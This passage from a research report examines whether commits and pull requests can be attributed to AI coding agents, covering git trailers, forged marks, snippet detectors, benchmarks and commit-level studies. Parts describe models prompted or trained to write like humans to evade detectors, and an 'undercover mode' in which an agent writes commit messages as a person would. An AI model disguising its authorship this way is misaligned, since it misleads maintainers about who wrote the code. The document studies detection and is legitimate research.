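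These individual posts don't show how common each motive is. Developers who never think about attribution may matter more than any of these groups, because they leave whatever mark the default produces. That would help explain why changing a default, as VS Code did, can affect so many commits at once.

### Marks that anyone can type

A trailer is text, so anyone who can commit can credit an agent that had no part in the work. Ana could write the playlist fix by hand and add `Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>` as a joke, or so she can blame Claude if the fix fails. Git would store the line the same way it stores a genuine one. She could also set the author's name to `devin-ai-integration[bot]`.

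The accuracy checks described earlier don't rule out forged marks. Reading the commit messages, as Khosravani and Mockus did, can reveal that "Claude" is a person's name, but it can't reveal a well-made forgery. Their perfect score for bot identities means only that every sampled commit had the right name in the right form, so the bot may not have made all of them.

Forgery is probably rare in ordinary projects, since few people gain from it. It matters more when someone has a reason to mislead, such as shifting blame for harmful code onto an agent or its maker. Accidental mislabeling may well be more common, and a single bug in a popular program such as VS Code can cause it.

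### What to infer from a mark, or from none

How much a missing mark reveals depends on two quantities. Let *a* be the agent share, and let *k* be the fraction of agent commits that keep a recognisable mark. If no human commits have false marks, the fraction of unmarked commits that come from agents is

*a*(1 − *k*) / (1 − *ak*).

As agents write more of the code, a missing mark becomes weaker evidence of human work, even if developers remove marks no more often. If agents made 200 of 1,000 commits and half of those kept their marks, 100 of the 900 unmarked commits would be theirs, or 11%. If only a fifth kept their marks, most unmarked commits would still be human, with agents responsible for 160 of 960, or 17%. But if agents made 600 of the 1,000 commits and half of those kept their marks, 300 of the 700 unmarked commits would be theirs, or 43%.

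A developer's earlier commits can help explain a missing mark. If Ana's commits have carried Claude's trailer for months and one lacks it, she may well have written that one herself, though she may also have let the agent edit the files and then committed them by hand. If none of her commits has ever had a trailer, we can learn almost nothing from its absence in the latest one, because she may have turned the marks off at the start.

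A mark's presence is usually better evidence than its absence. Most marks come from default settings, and few people have a reason to fake one, so a trailer makes it likely that the agent took part. The evidence is weaker if the software that added the mark has a known fault, or if the committer would benefit from blaming an agent. A pull request opened from Devin's own GitHub account is stronger evidence than Devin's name in a commit, because opening the pull request requires a login.

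## Can the code itself show that a model wrote it?

When a commit has no mark and its author's earlier work offers no clue, the code may be the only evidence. Some detectors estimate from a snippet alone whether a model wrote it. They may measure features of style, check how predictable the code is to a language model, or use a neural network trained on labelled examples. All three kinds can do well on code like their training data, but most detectors do much worse on other code.

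### Measuring style

Programmers have habits in how they name variables, lay out lines and write comments. Long before models wrote much code, researchers used these habits to work out which of several people had written a program, a method called code stylometry. Similar methods can help distinguish code written by people from code written by models.

Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) tried about 30 such features in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, their paper for a competition in detecting AI-generated code. They measured the share of lines that are comments, the share of words in those comments that are verbs, and the share of verbs in names (such as `load` in `load_playlist`). Other features describe the code's structure, such as how many branches a function has. Many detectors take these from a syntax tree, which a parser builds to show how statements and expressions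 nest. The team found only two features consistently useful: how many comments there are and how many of their words are verbs.

Khamitov (2026), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Code in Multiple Programming Languages and Domains*, compared many methods and reached a similar result. The method that worked best on unfamiliar code used only the comments. This makes sense because comments are closer to ordinary prose than the rest of a program, and whoever writes them can word them freely. But a developer can delete comments, or tell an agent to write fewer, without changing what the program does.

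Some other cues are artifacts of how people collected the data. Yotkova and colleagues found a stray line containing only the name of the language, such as `python`, in about 5,000 of the competition's 500,000 training samples. They attribute these lines to models imitating the formatting of a chat answer. Such a line would normally break a program, so it would rarely survive in a working repository.

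Code length can also be a misleading clue. *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Ispas and Nisioi, 2026) reports that AI-written samples in the training data averaged 1,053 characters and human ones 600, but most of those samples are in Python. In C++ and Java the human code was longer, so a detector that had learned to treat long code as AI-written would be wrong about the pattern in those languages.

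### Measuring predictability

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity summarises how well it predicted the tokens that actually came next. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose the model gave the four tokens in a line probabilities of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0625, and the perplexity is 2, the same as if each token had been one of two equally likely options. If the author had instead ended the line with an unusual variable name, with a probability of about 0.001, the perplexity would be about 8.

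Models tend to produce likely tokens, so low perplexity is a sign of AI writing. Early detectors for prose relied on it, as *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) recounts, but detectors built for one family of models could fail on another. A further problem with code is that its grammar makes many tokens predictable, which lowers the perplexity of human and AI code alike. For example, after `for i in range`, the next token is almost certainly an opening bracket.

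Later methods compare the code with alternatives. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and measures how far its probability falls, since a model's own output tends to be more probable than slightly altered versions of it. DetectCodeGPT adapts this idea to code by adding spaces and line breaks, though a code formatter would probably weaken this signal. Fast-DetectGPT instead compares each token with others that the model could have generated, so it does not need to alter the passage. None of these methods needs labelled examples of AI code for training.

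### Training a classifier

A neural classifier usually starts from a model already trained on large amounts of code, such as CodeBERT. Researchers fine-tune it (train it further) on snippets labelled "human" or "AI", and it learns for itself which patterns separate them. GPTSniffer, an early example, used CodeBERT to recognise code from ChatGPT. Khamitov reports that it was over 95% accurate on Java code from GitHub, but that test covered only one generator and one language.

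Recent entries also fine-tune much larger models. In *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026) trained a model to answer, with a single token, whether a code snippet was machine-generated. The training was essential because, without it, the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 answered "human" almost every time and so recognised only 3.5% of the AI-written samples.

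### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on how well detectors generalise comes from three related collections. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) introduced DroidCollection and DroidDetect, a set of detectors trained on it. The competition *SemEval-2026 Task 13* (ACL) took its data largely from DroidCollection, and its organisers promised large differences between the training and test data. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) extended DroidCollection with newer models and two more languages.

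| | DroidCollection | SemEval-2026 Task 13 (human or AI) | AICD Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2025 | 2026 | February 2026 |
| Samples | 1.06 million | 1.1 million | 2.05 million |
| Languages | 7 | 3 in training, 8 in the test | 9 |
| Models that wrote the AI code | 43 | Several families | 77, from 11 families |
| What detectors must decide | Human or AI, with further classes for mixed and disguised code | Human or AI; separate tasks cover model families and mixed code | Human or AI; which model family; human, AI, mixed or disguised |

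Because the three share so much data, similar results on them are not fully independent confirmation.

Their main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each class, such as human and AI, with equal weight. About 78% of the code in AICD Bench's human-or-AI test is human-written. On that test, random guessing gets a macro-F1 of 0.46, labelling everything human gets 0.44, and labelling everything AI gets 0.18. DroidCollection's scores instead weight each class by its size.

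### New languages, kinds of code and models

DroidDetect scored 0.99 at separating human from AI samples when trained on all of DroidCollection's languages and kinds of code. Orel and colleagues also trained versions on narrower data. A version trained only on Python scored 0.99 on Python and between 0.80 and 0.89 on the other languages. Scores fell much further when the kind of code changed. A version trained on solutions to programming contests scored 0.98 on similar solutions, but only 0.61 on research code and 0.50 on general-purpose code, most of it from GitHub.

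AICD Bench shows the same pattern. Its detectors were trained on contest code in C++, Java and Python, and the table gives their average macro-F1 on different parts of the human-or-AI test.

| Test code | Languages seen in training | New languages |
|---|---|---|
| Contest solutions | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Research and general-purpose code | 0.20 | 0.21 |

These averages include all six classifiers that used syntax-tree features, which each scored 0.18 overall, exactly what they would get by labelling everything AI. None of the other trained detectors beat random guessing, and neither did Fast-DetectGPT, which scored 0.45. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model prompted to reason about each snippet, did best, scoring 0.62 on a 5% sample of the data.

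Training on more varied code can fix much of this. The original GPTSniffer averaged only 0.52 across DroidCollection's languages, while Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.77. After the researchers retrained GPTSniffer on DroidCollection, it averaged 0.97, so its original weakness lay mainly in its training data. But a public repository may contain kinds of code that are missing from even a varied training set.

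SemEval tested how well teams could do without training on such code. Teams could use only the supplied training data, which was all contest code and 91.5% Python. The test added five languages as well as research and production code. The table compares macro-F1 on the test with macro-F1 on validation data, which resembled the training data. It includes an entry by Skurla, Macko and Simko that placed tenth of 81 (*mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026).

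| Detector | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters (Berdichevsky and colleagues) | 0.996 | 0.789 |
| CodeBERT with varied training (Ispas and Nisioi) | Not reported | 0.737 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters (Skurla and colleagues) | Not reported | 0.698 |
| Two comment features and one for syntax errors (Yotkova and colleagues) | 0.648 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters (Berdichevsky and colleagues) | 0.991 | 0.450 |
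| Organisers' CodeBERT baseline | Not reported | 0.305 |
| GraphCodeBERT features (Yotkova and colleagues) | 0.982 | 0.251, on 1,000 samples |

Validation scores barely predicted how well a detector would do on unfamiliar code. The two Qwen models differed by half a percentage point in validation and by 34 points in the test. The simple style detector did almost as well in the test as in validation, but it wasn't very accurate to begin with.

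The two CodeBERT results show how much the training procedure matters. Ispas and Nisioi gave the three languages equal weight and randomly removed comments, imports and literal values during training so the model would depend less on them. They also adjusted the score above which a snippet counts as AI-written. Even so, their detector misclassified about 20% of JavaScript samples, compared with 14% for C++ and Java.

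The probability cut-off for labelling code as AI-written can matter as much as the detection model. Skurla and colleagues' detector scored only 0.480 with the usual cut-off of 0.5, but 0.698 when they labelled a snippet as AI-written only if the model gave a probability of 1. A maintainer has no labelled test set for finding the best cut-off for a particular project.

New models are another source of error, but there is less evidence about them. In AICD Bench's task of identifying which model family wrote a piece of code, average macro-F1 fell from 0.149 for models seen in training to 0.046 for new models from the same families. That task is much harder than recognising AI code in general, so a detector could fail it and still correctly classify the code as AI-written.

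Neither DroidCollection nor AICD Bench includes code from Anthropic's Claude models, and the OpenAI models in AICD Bench are GPT-4o and its smaller version. Detectors' scores on them therefore don't directly show how well the detectors recognise code from the agents people use now.

### Mixed and disguised code

Developers often combine their own code with a model's. To imitate this, DroidCollection includes programs that a person started and a model continued, filled in, or rewrote. When Orel and colleagues made this mixed code a third class, DroidDetect's score fell only from 0.99 to about 0.95.

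In AICD Bench, the best detector achieved a macro-F1 of 0.62 at separating human, AI, mixed and disguised code. It recognised 39% of the mixed samples and labelled another 58% as fully AI-written. Most of its errors were on sources it had not seen in training, especially a set of human programs that a Llama model had rewritten. Whether some of these count as errors depends on the definition, because "AI-written" may be a reasonable description of the text if a model rewrites a whole program, even though a person designed it.

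Disguised samples, which researchers call adversarial, come from models prompted or trained to write more like people. For DroidCollection, researchers told models to write like a human, and trained some on 157,000 pairs of human and AI answers to prefer the human style. The table shows how often detectors recognised these samples and how often they wrongly flagged human code.

| Detector | Human samples flagged | Disguised samples recognised |
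|---|---|---|
| DroidDetect, large | 2% | 92% |
| GPTSniffer, retrained | 3% | 55% |
| DroidDetect, base | 7% | 92% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 16% | 48% |
| GPTSniffer, original | 35% | 49% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 47% | 10% |

GPTZero flagged human code as AI-written almost five times as often as it flagged disguised AI code. DroidDetect did well, scoring 92%, but its training data included the same kinds of disguise, so it may do worse on other kinds.

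### False alarms

A false alarm could lead a maintainer to reject honest work or accuse its author of lying. If a model wrote only 5% of a project's snippets, DroidDetect's best false-alarm rate of 2% would still make more than a quarter of its flags wrong, even if it caught all of the model's code.

Detectors can wrongly flag human code far more often when the code is unfamiliar. Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned CodeBERT and reached an F1 above 0.99 on familiar data. On new languages and kinds of code, its recall was 0.879 but its precision was only 0.221, meaning that about 22% of the code it flagged was AI-written. About 22% of the labelled test samples released by the organisers were AI-written too. If the full test set had the same mix, the detector also flagged nearly 90% of the human code, and flagged code was no more likely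 to be AI-written than any other code in the test.

In AICD Bench's four-class task, the best detector misclassified 23% of human-written samples, mostly as "mixed" rather than "AI".

Orel and colleagues also looked at the samples that every detector got wrong in the human-or-AI test. All were human code labelled as AI. This may partly be an artefact, because if the comparison included the classifiers that seem to have labelled everything AI, human samples were the only ones that every detector could get wrong. The researchers read the samples and found no consistent features typical of models, such as wordy comments or unusual names. They concluded that the code was unlike the human code in the training data. People with uncommon styles may therefore be at greater risk of a false accusation.

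### Why code reveals less than prose

A programmer usually has fewer ways to express an idea than a prose writer does, because code has to satisfy a compiler or interpreter. Keywords, brackets and the names of library functions are fixed, and changing one can break the program. Many projects also run a formatter, which rewrites spacing and line breaks to a standard layout, and a linter, which reports problems such as unused variables and names that violate the project's rules. When people and models submit code through the same tools, those tools remove much of the layout evidence that could distinguish them.

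Many small tasks also have one natural solution. Two competent programmers asked to add up a list in Python might both write `sum(numbers)`, and so might a model. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, suggest that this limits the variety of contest solutions in particular. Their detector labelled a human-written function as AI when its body was the single line `return sorted(arr)[:n//2]`. They attribute the error to the function's brevity and lack of comments. The detector also labelled a GPT-4 function as human because its chatty comments resembled a tutorial.

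Models learn to program largely from code that people have published, so their output resembles it. The clearest case is StarCoder, a model family trained mainly on open-source code. The best detector in AICD Bench's model-family task labelled 48% of StarCoder's samples as human. It recognised 81% of the samples from OpenAI's models and mistook fewer than 1% for human code. However, the OpenAI samples came from only two closely related models and so were more uniform.

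Human code is also becoming less distinct as people write alongside models. DroidCollection did not exclude human samples from after AI assistants became popular, and it acknowledges that some may contain AI code. To limit the harm, the researchers left the 7% of human samples that most confused an earlier detector out of the final training. This can remove mislabelled code, but it can also remove code by people who write in unusual ways.

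### From a whole function to a small edit

Benchmarks mostly test complete functions or files, whereas much everyday work consists of changing a few lines. If Claude Code fixed Ana's crash on an empty playlist, the change might be only two lines, shown here with plus signs:

```
 def play_next(playlist):
+    if not playlist:
+        return
     track = playlist[0]
```

A two-line fix may have almost no style to measure, and a person could easily have written the same lines. The existing code can determine the variable names and indentation, and an obvious fix needs no comment. An agent also reads the surrounding file before it edits, and may have instructions to follow the project's conventions.

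AICD Bench and DroidCollection exclude samples shorter than six lines, so their scores don't cover edits like Ana's fix. Chauhan and Nur tested a detector on familiar data and found that cutting its input from 512 tokens to 64 lowered macro-F1 from 0.993 to 0.946. That loss is modest, but Ana's fix is only about ten tokens long, and the test didn't include unfamiliar code.

Giving the detector the whole file would provide more text, but nearly all of it would be older code by other people, so the result would describe the file rather than the edit. Changes that only delete lines leave no new code to examine. A detector for real commits can also use the commit message and the pattern of changed files, which an isolated snippet doesn't have.

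## Can an unmarked commit or pull request be recognised as an agent's?

Besides code, a commit has a message and a pattern of changed files, and a pull request adds a title and a description. Agents usually write this text too, and it identifies them much better than their code does. Detectors that use it can help a maintainer decide which commits to check first. But in established projects, where agents make a small share of the commits, most of the commits these detectors flag appear to be by people.

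### Telling five agents apart

In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a classifier to identify which agent had produced a pull request, using 33,580 pull requests from the AIDev dataset by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Ghaleb described each pull request with 41 measurements, such as the length of its description, the share of its commit messages with more than one line, and the density of comments in the new code. The classifier, which combined many small decision trees, achieved a weighted F1 of 97.2%. This is the average of the F1 scores for each agent, weighted by its number of pull requests.

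The classifier did much worse than this average on Claude Code. It recognised only 57% of the agent's 458 pull requests and attributed 137 of the others to Devin. Claude Code made up 1.4% of the data and Codex 65%, so errors on Claude Code hardly affected the average.

Ghaleb suggests that maintainers could use such a model to flag likely AI-generated pull requests. The experiment doesn't show that this would work, because every pull request in it came from an agent. The classifier would assign even a human-written pull request to one of the five agents.

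The classifier could also use the agents' own marks. A trailer takes up a separate line, so it turns a one-line commit message into a longer one. A later study, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), found that 84% of Devin's commit messages had several lines, but only 28% did once the marks were removed. For Copilot, the figure fell from 55% to 2%.

The marks also led to a wrong description of Codex. The first study described Codex's messages as unusually detailed because the share of multi-line messages was the most useful measurement for identifying Codex. The later study found that the messages were unusually short, with a median of 35 characters. Codex stood out because its messages lacked the extra lines that other agents' messages had.

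### Telling agents from people

AgenTag, the system in the later study, compares agents' pull requests with human ones. Ghaleb first removed trailers, links to the agents' websites, standard template text and the agents' names. A neural network then learned to convert pull requests into lists of numbers, with similar lists for pull requests from the same kind of author. AgenTag assigned each new pull request to the group whose average list was closest to its own.

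AgenTag reached an F1 of 0.89 on equal numbers of agent and human pull requests. It scored 0.85 using only the title and description, and 0.65 using only the code.

Some of this success could reflect differences between projects, since the human pull requests came from more popular repositories. Ghaleb ran a stricter test on the 810 repositories that had both human and agent pull requests, keeping the test repositories out of training. The version that used only titles and descriptions still scored 0.81. That score is a better guide than 0.89 for a maintainer whose project wasn't in the training data.

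AgenTag also had an average ROC AUC of 0.84 for detecting agents absent from its training data. Ghaleb trained it on four agents and tested whether it could identify pull requests from the fifth as belonging to none of them. The test included no human pull requests, so the score does not show how well AgenTag separates a new agent from a person.

Removing the marks affected results for some agents much more than others. When AgenTag was used to identify the specific agent, its F1 fell from 0.717 to 0.446 for Claude Code but by only 0.009 for Codex. AIDev identifies Claude Code's pull requests by their trailer, so a test that leaves the trailer in partly measures whether the system can find the text that determined the label.

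### Agent work in the human data

Some of the pull requests labelled as human in AIDev involved an agent. Of the 6,618 that Ghaleb examined, 334 (5.0%) contained an explicit sign of one, such as a trailer naming the agent or a link to a session. This is a minimum, because the count misses agent work that left no marks. Ghaleb excluded ordinary co-author and sign-off trailers because people also use them. Including them would have roughly tripled the figure.

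These labelling errors affect detectors as well as comparisons of human and agent code. A detector trained on this data learns to classify some agent work as human. When it is tested on the same kind of data, correctly flagging a mislabelled pull request counts as a false positive.

Ghaleb then used AgenTag to search for more agent work among the pull requests labelled human. It gave 693 of them (10.5%) a probability above 0.5 of being an agent's, and 87 a probability above 0.9. AgenTag had no access to the marks, yet 39.1% of those 87 had one, compared with 5.0% of the whole group. A very high score is therefore evidence that an agent was involved. Ghaleb also read the 40 pull requests with the highest scores. Fourteen disclosed AI use, another 16 had the structured layout typical of agents, and the other ten were inconclusive.

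AgenTag also seems to miss many agent-assisted pull requests. The same figures imply that only about 130 of the 334 with marks scored above 0.5, so it classified some 60% of the openly agent-assisted ones as human. Agents may have contributed little to some of these, and training AgenTag on similar pull requests labelled as human would have lowered their scores. But people submitted them as their own after using an agent, which is close to what maintainers want to detect.

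### Testing on whole project histories

Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors on individual commits, keeping the share of agent commits the same as in real projects. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories, covering three 15-month periods: before AI assistants, after assistants but before agents, and from June 2025 to August 2026, when several agents were available. The main detection test used commits from the last period. Agents made 5.9% of them, and nearly all of those came from Claude Code or Copilot. The researchers left out Codex because their rules could not identify its commits.

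They masked the marks by deleting lines that credited an agent and replacing any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They also tested each detector only on repositories outside its training data.

One detector used 32 measurements of each commit, such as message length and the number of lines changed per file. Another used vocabulary, giving more weight to words that are rare across commits. The researchers tested the vocabulary detector on the message, the changed code, and both together.

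| Evidence | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary of message and code | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
| Vocabulary of message only | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
| Vocabulary of code only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |
| 32 measurements | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.473 |

Adding the code to the message left the ROC AUC unchanged.

Larger models showed the same pattern. On a balanced sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol reached 0.802 after seeing 16 labelled examples, about the same as the vocabulary detector's 0.799. CodeBERT, the code model that many snippet detectors use, reached 0.852 from messages alone but only 0.589 from code alone. The message-only detector's precision would still have been only 0.169 at the real share of agent commits.

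### Why the message gives agents away

Claude Code's messages are about seven times as long as human ones. Horikawa and colleagues took the median message length in each repository and found a typical value of 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people.

This is probably because a long message takes an agent almost no effort, while a developer has to type it. Ana might write only "Fix crash on empty playlist". Claude Code might add a paragraph on the cause and a list of the functions it changed. In Ghaleb's data, 74% of Claude Code's pull requests had commit messages with a summary line followed by a bulleted list.

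When Horikawa and colleagues removed the message measurements from the 32-measurement detector, its ROC AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.645. Removing any other group of measurements made little difference. A simpler detector that counted only changed lines, changed files and words in the message scored 0.789.

To test whether agent commits could still be recognised without size as a clue, the researchers paired them with human commits from the same repository, language and month that had similar numbers of message words, changed lines and changed files. The table shows the results for the detector that uses 32 measurements. The message lengths in the table are medians over all of an agent's commits, so the figure for Claude Code differs from the 73 above. The median for human commits is nine words.

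| Agent | Commits collected | Median message length | ROC AUC, all commits | ROC AUC, similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 141,034 | 65 words | 0.786 | 0.543 |
| Copilot | 27,179 | 14 words | 0.824 | 0.692 |
| Cursor | 1,160 | 36 words | 0.879 | 0.655 |
| Jules | 313 | 56 words | 0.853 | 0.675 |
| Devin | 75 | 60 words | 0.904 | 0.703 |

For Claude Code, the detector was barely better than guessing on commits of similar size. The vocabulary detector's score also dropped, from 0.860 to 0.600, or to 0.533 when it used only the code. Both detectors had mostly learned that Claude Code writes long messages about large changes.

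A developer could remove much of this evidence by adding one line to `CLAUDE.md` asking for short commit messages, though neither Ghaleb nor Horikawa and colleagues tested how well that works. A squash merge can also remove it by accident. In the earlier example, the maintainer merged Ana's pull request under its title alone, which left Claude Code's long messages and trailers out of the main branch.

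Message length is also a poor clue for agents that write little. A detector trained to look for long messages would probably miss many commits by Codex, whose messages in AIDev were short. Horikawa and colleagues excluded Codex, so their results may be too optimistic for projects where it is common.

### Standard text as a hidden label

Routine text can identify an agent even if it never mentions AI. In Ghaleb's data, 97% of Copilot's pull requests began with a commit called "Initial plan". Copilot also tends to add a co-author trailer naming the person who assigned the task, such as `Co-authored-by: Ana Ruiz`. People use the same kind of trailer to credit colleagues, but Horikawa and colleagues found one in 85% of the Copilot messages they sampled and only 6% of the human ones.

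They removed both kinds of line before training the vocabulary detector. With the lines left in, the detector's ROC AUC for Copilot on commits of similar size rose from 0.737 to 0.907. If a study deleted only agents' names, this hidden label would still affect its results.

AgenTag removes the trailers but keeps the phrase "Initial plan", which Ghaleb counts as a habit of the agent. Keeping it makes sense if the aim is to find Copilot's work as it looks today. But a detector that relies on the phrase will stop working when GitHub changes it, and its score doesn't show that Copilot writes or programs in a recognisable style.

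Copilot's detection scores changed along with its standard text. Horikawa and colleagues trained the detector, which uses 32 measurements, on commits from June 2025 and then left it unchanged. Its ROC AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. In February 2026, 26.3% of Copilot's messages contained an "Initial plan" line. By April only 8.8% did, though this share later recovered too.

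This detector doesn't use words as input, so it couldn't have detected the phrase itself. The phrase often appears when someone squash-merges a pull request and keeps a list of its original commits, which lengthens the combined message. With fewer such lists, Copilot's messages would have looked more like human ones.

A change to the product may have contributed to the drop in April. Until the end of March 2026, Copilot's cloud agent always worked through a pull request. After that, it could work on a branch without opening one, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026). But the change doesn't explain the recovery, and nobody has shown that it caused the drop.

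### New agents and later months

New agents appear often, so a useful detector would need to recognise ones that were not in its training data. Horikawa and colleagues trained detectors on four agents at a time and tested them on commits by the fifth, mixed with human commits. On Claude Code, the vocabulary detector scored 0.524, almost the same as guessing, so the words that identify other agents were little help. The detector with 32 measurements scored 0.702. On Copilot, the vocabulary detector scored 0.630 and the other scored 0.706.

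The detector with 32 measurements reached at least 0.893 on Cursor, Devin and Jules, but those results come from far fewer commits. Most of the agent commits used to train it came from Claude Code, which also writes long messages, so the high scores may reflect only that these agents write long messages like Claude Code's.

With a cut-off for flagging commits chosen on the other four agents, the detector with 32 measurements found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Its ROC AUC of 0.702 was much better than guessing, but ROC AUC measures how well a detector ranks commits, regardless of the cut-off. A maintainer facing a new agent would have no labelled commits from it to use in choosing a better cut-off.

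A fixed detector can go out of date even for an agent in its training data. With the model and cut-off from June 2025, the detector with 32 measurements found at most 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any later month. Its precision rose from 0.028 to 0.320 because Claude Code's share of the tested commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%, not because the detector improved.

Retraining improved detection of Claude Code's commits. On commits from August 2026, the vocabulary detector scored 0.631 when trained only on data from June 2025 and 0.801 when trained on data up to July 2026. But the labels for new training data come from agents' marks, so if developers stopped leaving marks, researchers would also lose the examples they need to keep detectors up to date.

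### Human commits are changing too

Human commits have become somewhat more like agents' commits. In the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues studied, the median human commit message grew from seven words before AI assistants to eight and then nine. The median human change grew from 16 lines to 21, with all of the increase in the most recent period.

Agent commits are harder to distinguish from current human commits than from older ones. The detector with 32 measurements had a ROC AUC of 0.841 when trained against human commits from the middle period, and 0.792 when trained against current ones. Ghaleb suggests that researchers could use human data from before agents existed, to avoid including agent work mislabelled as human. But that would also make agents seem easier to distinguish from people working today than they are.

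Code style is shifting as well. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, examined over 20,000 repositories linked to research papers. In the Python code, the share of function names in snake case (lower-case words joined by underscores, as in `play_next`) rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. The language models they tested used this style more than human programmers did. Some of the trends they found began before language models were common, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

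Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, found that projects' naming styles are also becoming more alike. They measured each repository's style with 27 features and calculated the average difference between repositories created in the same quarter. For Python, this difference fell by 19.7% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. It also fell recently for the other five languages they studied. Their measure doesn't show what style the projects are converging on, or whether AI is the cause.

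At least two things could make human data look more like agents' work. Some of it may be unmarked agent work mislabelled as human, which would give detectors bad examples to learn from. People may also be picking up the style of the tools they use, so that the two groups overlap more even when the labels are correct. The second possibility is worse for honest contributors, because a person who writes careful, detailed commit messages would be more likely to be falsely accused. None of these studies can show how much each contributes.

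### What a flag is worth

A detector's precision depends heavily on the agent share, as the earlier example of 1,000 commits showed. If *a* is the agent share, *r* the recall and *f* the fraction of human commits that the detector wrongly flags, then

precision = *ar* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

In the main test by Horikawa and colleagues, the best detector's results imply that it flagged about 6.3% of human commits as agent-written. The table applies its error rates to 100,000 commits, first with the same share of agent commits as in the test and then with a share of 30%.

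| | 5.9% by agents | 30% by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 5,900 | 30,000 |
| Agent commits flagged | about 2,930 | about 14,910 |
| Human commits flagged | about 5,900 | about 4,390 |
| Precision | 0.33 | 0.77 |

At the higher share, more than three in four flags are correct, but the same detector still misses half of the agents' commits.

Maintainers would usually run a detector only on unmarked commits, where the agent share is lower than in the project as a whole. In the earlier example, where agents made 20% of all commits and half of those were still marked, agents made 11% of the unmarked commits. The detector's precision on them would be about 0.50.

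Most of the commits with the highest scores still don't come from agents. When Horikawa and colleagues took the top 1% according to the detector with 32 measurements, 31.6% were by agents. In a set of 100,000 commits, 5,900 of them by agents, a maintainer who read the top 1,000 would find about 316 of those. That is more than five times as many as in a random 1,000, so the scores are useful for choosing what to review, but they are far too unreliable for rejecting a contribution without other evidence.

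### Why the studies seem to disagree

Ghaleb concludes that undisclosed AI authorship can be detected from the text of a pull request, while Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors cannot replace recorded attribution. Most of the apparent conflict comes from the design of the tests.

| | Ghaleb's first study | AgenTag | Horikawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of five agents? | Agent or human? | Agent or human? |
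| Unit | Pull request | Pull request | Commit |
| Agent share | 100% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Marks | Left in | Removed | Removed |
| Test repositories kept out of training | No | In a separate check | Yes |
| Main result | F1 of 0.972 | F1 of 0.89 | ROC AUC of 0.859, precision of 0.332 |

The balance of the test set makes the largest difference. AgenTag would get an F1 of roughly 0.89 on a balanced set if it misclassified 11% of the agents' pull requests and 11% of the others. If agents had opened only 5.9% of the pull requests, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.34, very close to Horikawa and colleagues' best result. With AgenTag's score of 0.81 on unfamiliar repositories, the precision would be about 0.21.

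The two studies also report similar scores when they use similar evidence. On a balanced sample, Horikawa and colleagues' best detector had a weighted F1 of 0.780 from commit messages alone. AgenTag scored 0.769 from the commit messages of pull requests. Its higher overall score came from the title, the description and the other evidence that a pull request provides. That evidence helps a maintainer reviewing a new pull request, but it isn't available to a researcher who has only the Git history.

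Weighted F1 can be misleading when one group is much larger than the other. On the full set of commits, the best detector had a weighted F1 of 0.919 even though two-thirds of its flags were wrong, because it classified most of the human commits correctly and these made up most of the set.

The results for new agents measure different things, so they don't conflict either. AgenTag's 0.84 is for telling a new agent from known ones, while the 0.524 and 0.702 for Claude Code are for telling a new agent from people. A maintainer who wants to know whether an unfamiliar agent wrote a commit needs the second kind of result.

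### Masked commits and concealed ones

Both AgenTag and the detectors of Horikawa and colleagues were trained on agent work that developers had left marked. The researchers hid the marks but left everything else unchanged. Developers who want to hide an agent's involvement may change much more.

How well the results apply probably depends on why the mark is missing. If Ana only turns off Claude Code's trailer, her commits will still have its long messages, and a masked commit is a good stand-in for them. If she lets the agent edit the files but writes the commit message herself, a detector can use only the code and the size of the change. The code alone gave a ROC AUC of 0.716 at best, and close to 0.5 for Claude Code on changes of similar size. If she asks the agent to write messages the way she does, as Anthropic's undercover mode did for its staff, the message could even count as evidence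 that a person wrote the commit. Ghaleb acknowledges that such instructions could lower AgenTag's accuracy and leaves testing this to future work.

Maintainers often judge real unmarked contributions, but nobody knows how often they are right. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests described in their titles or labels as "slop" (low-quality AI output) or something similar. They found 1,786 in 76 repositories. Only 13.9% of these pull requests had disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. In 117 cases, the maintainer's only stated reason was that the work looked AI-generated.

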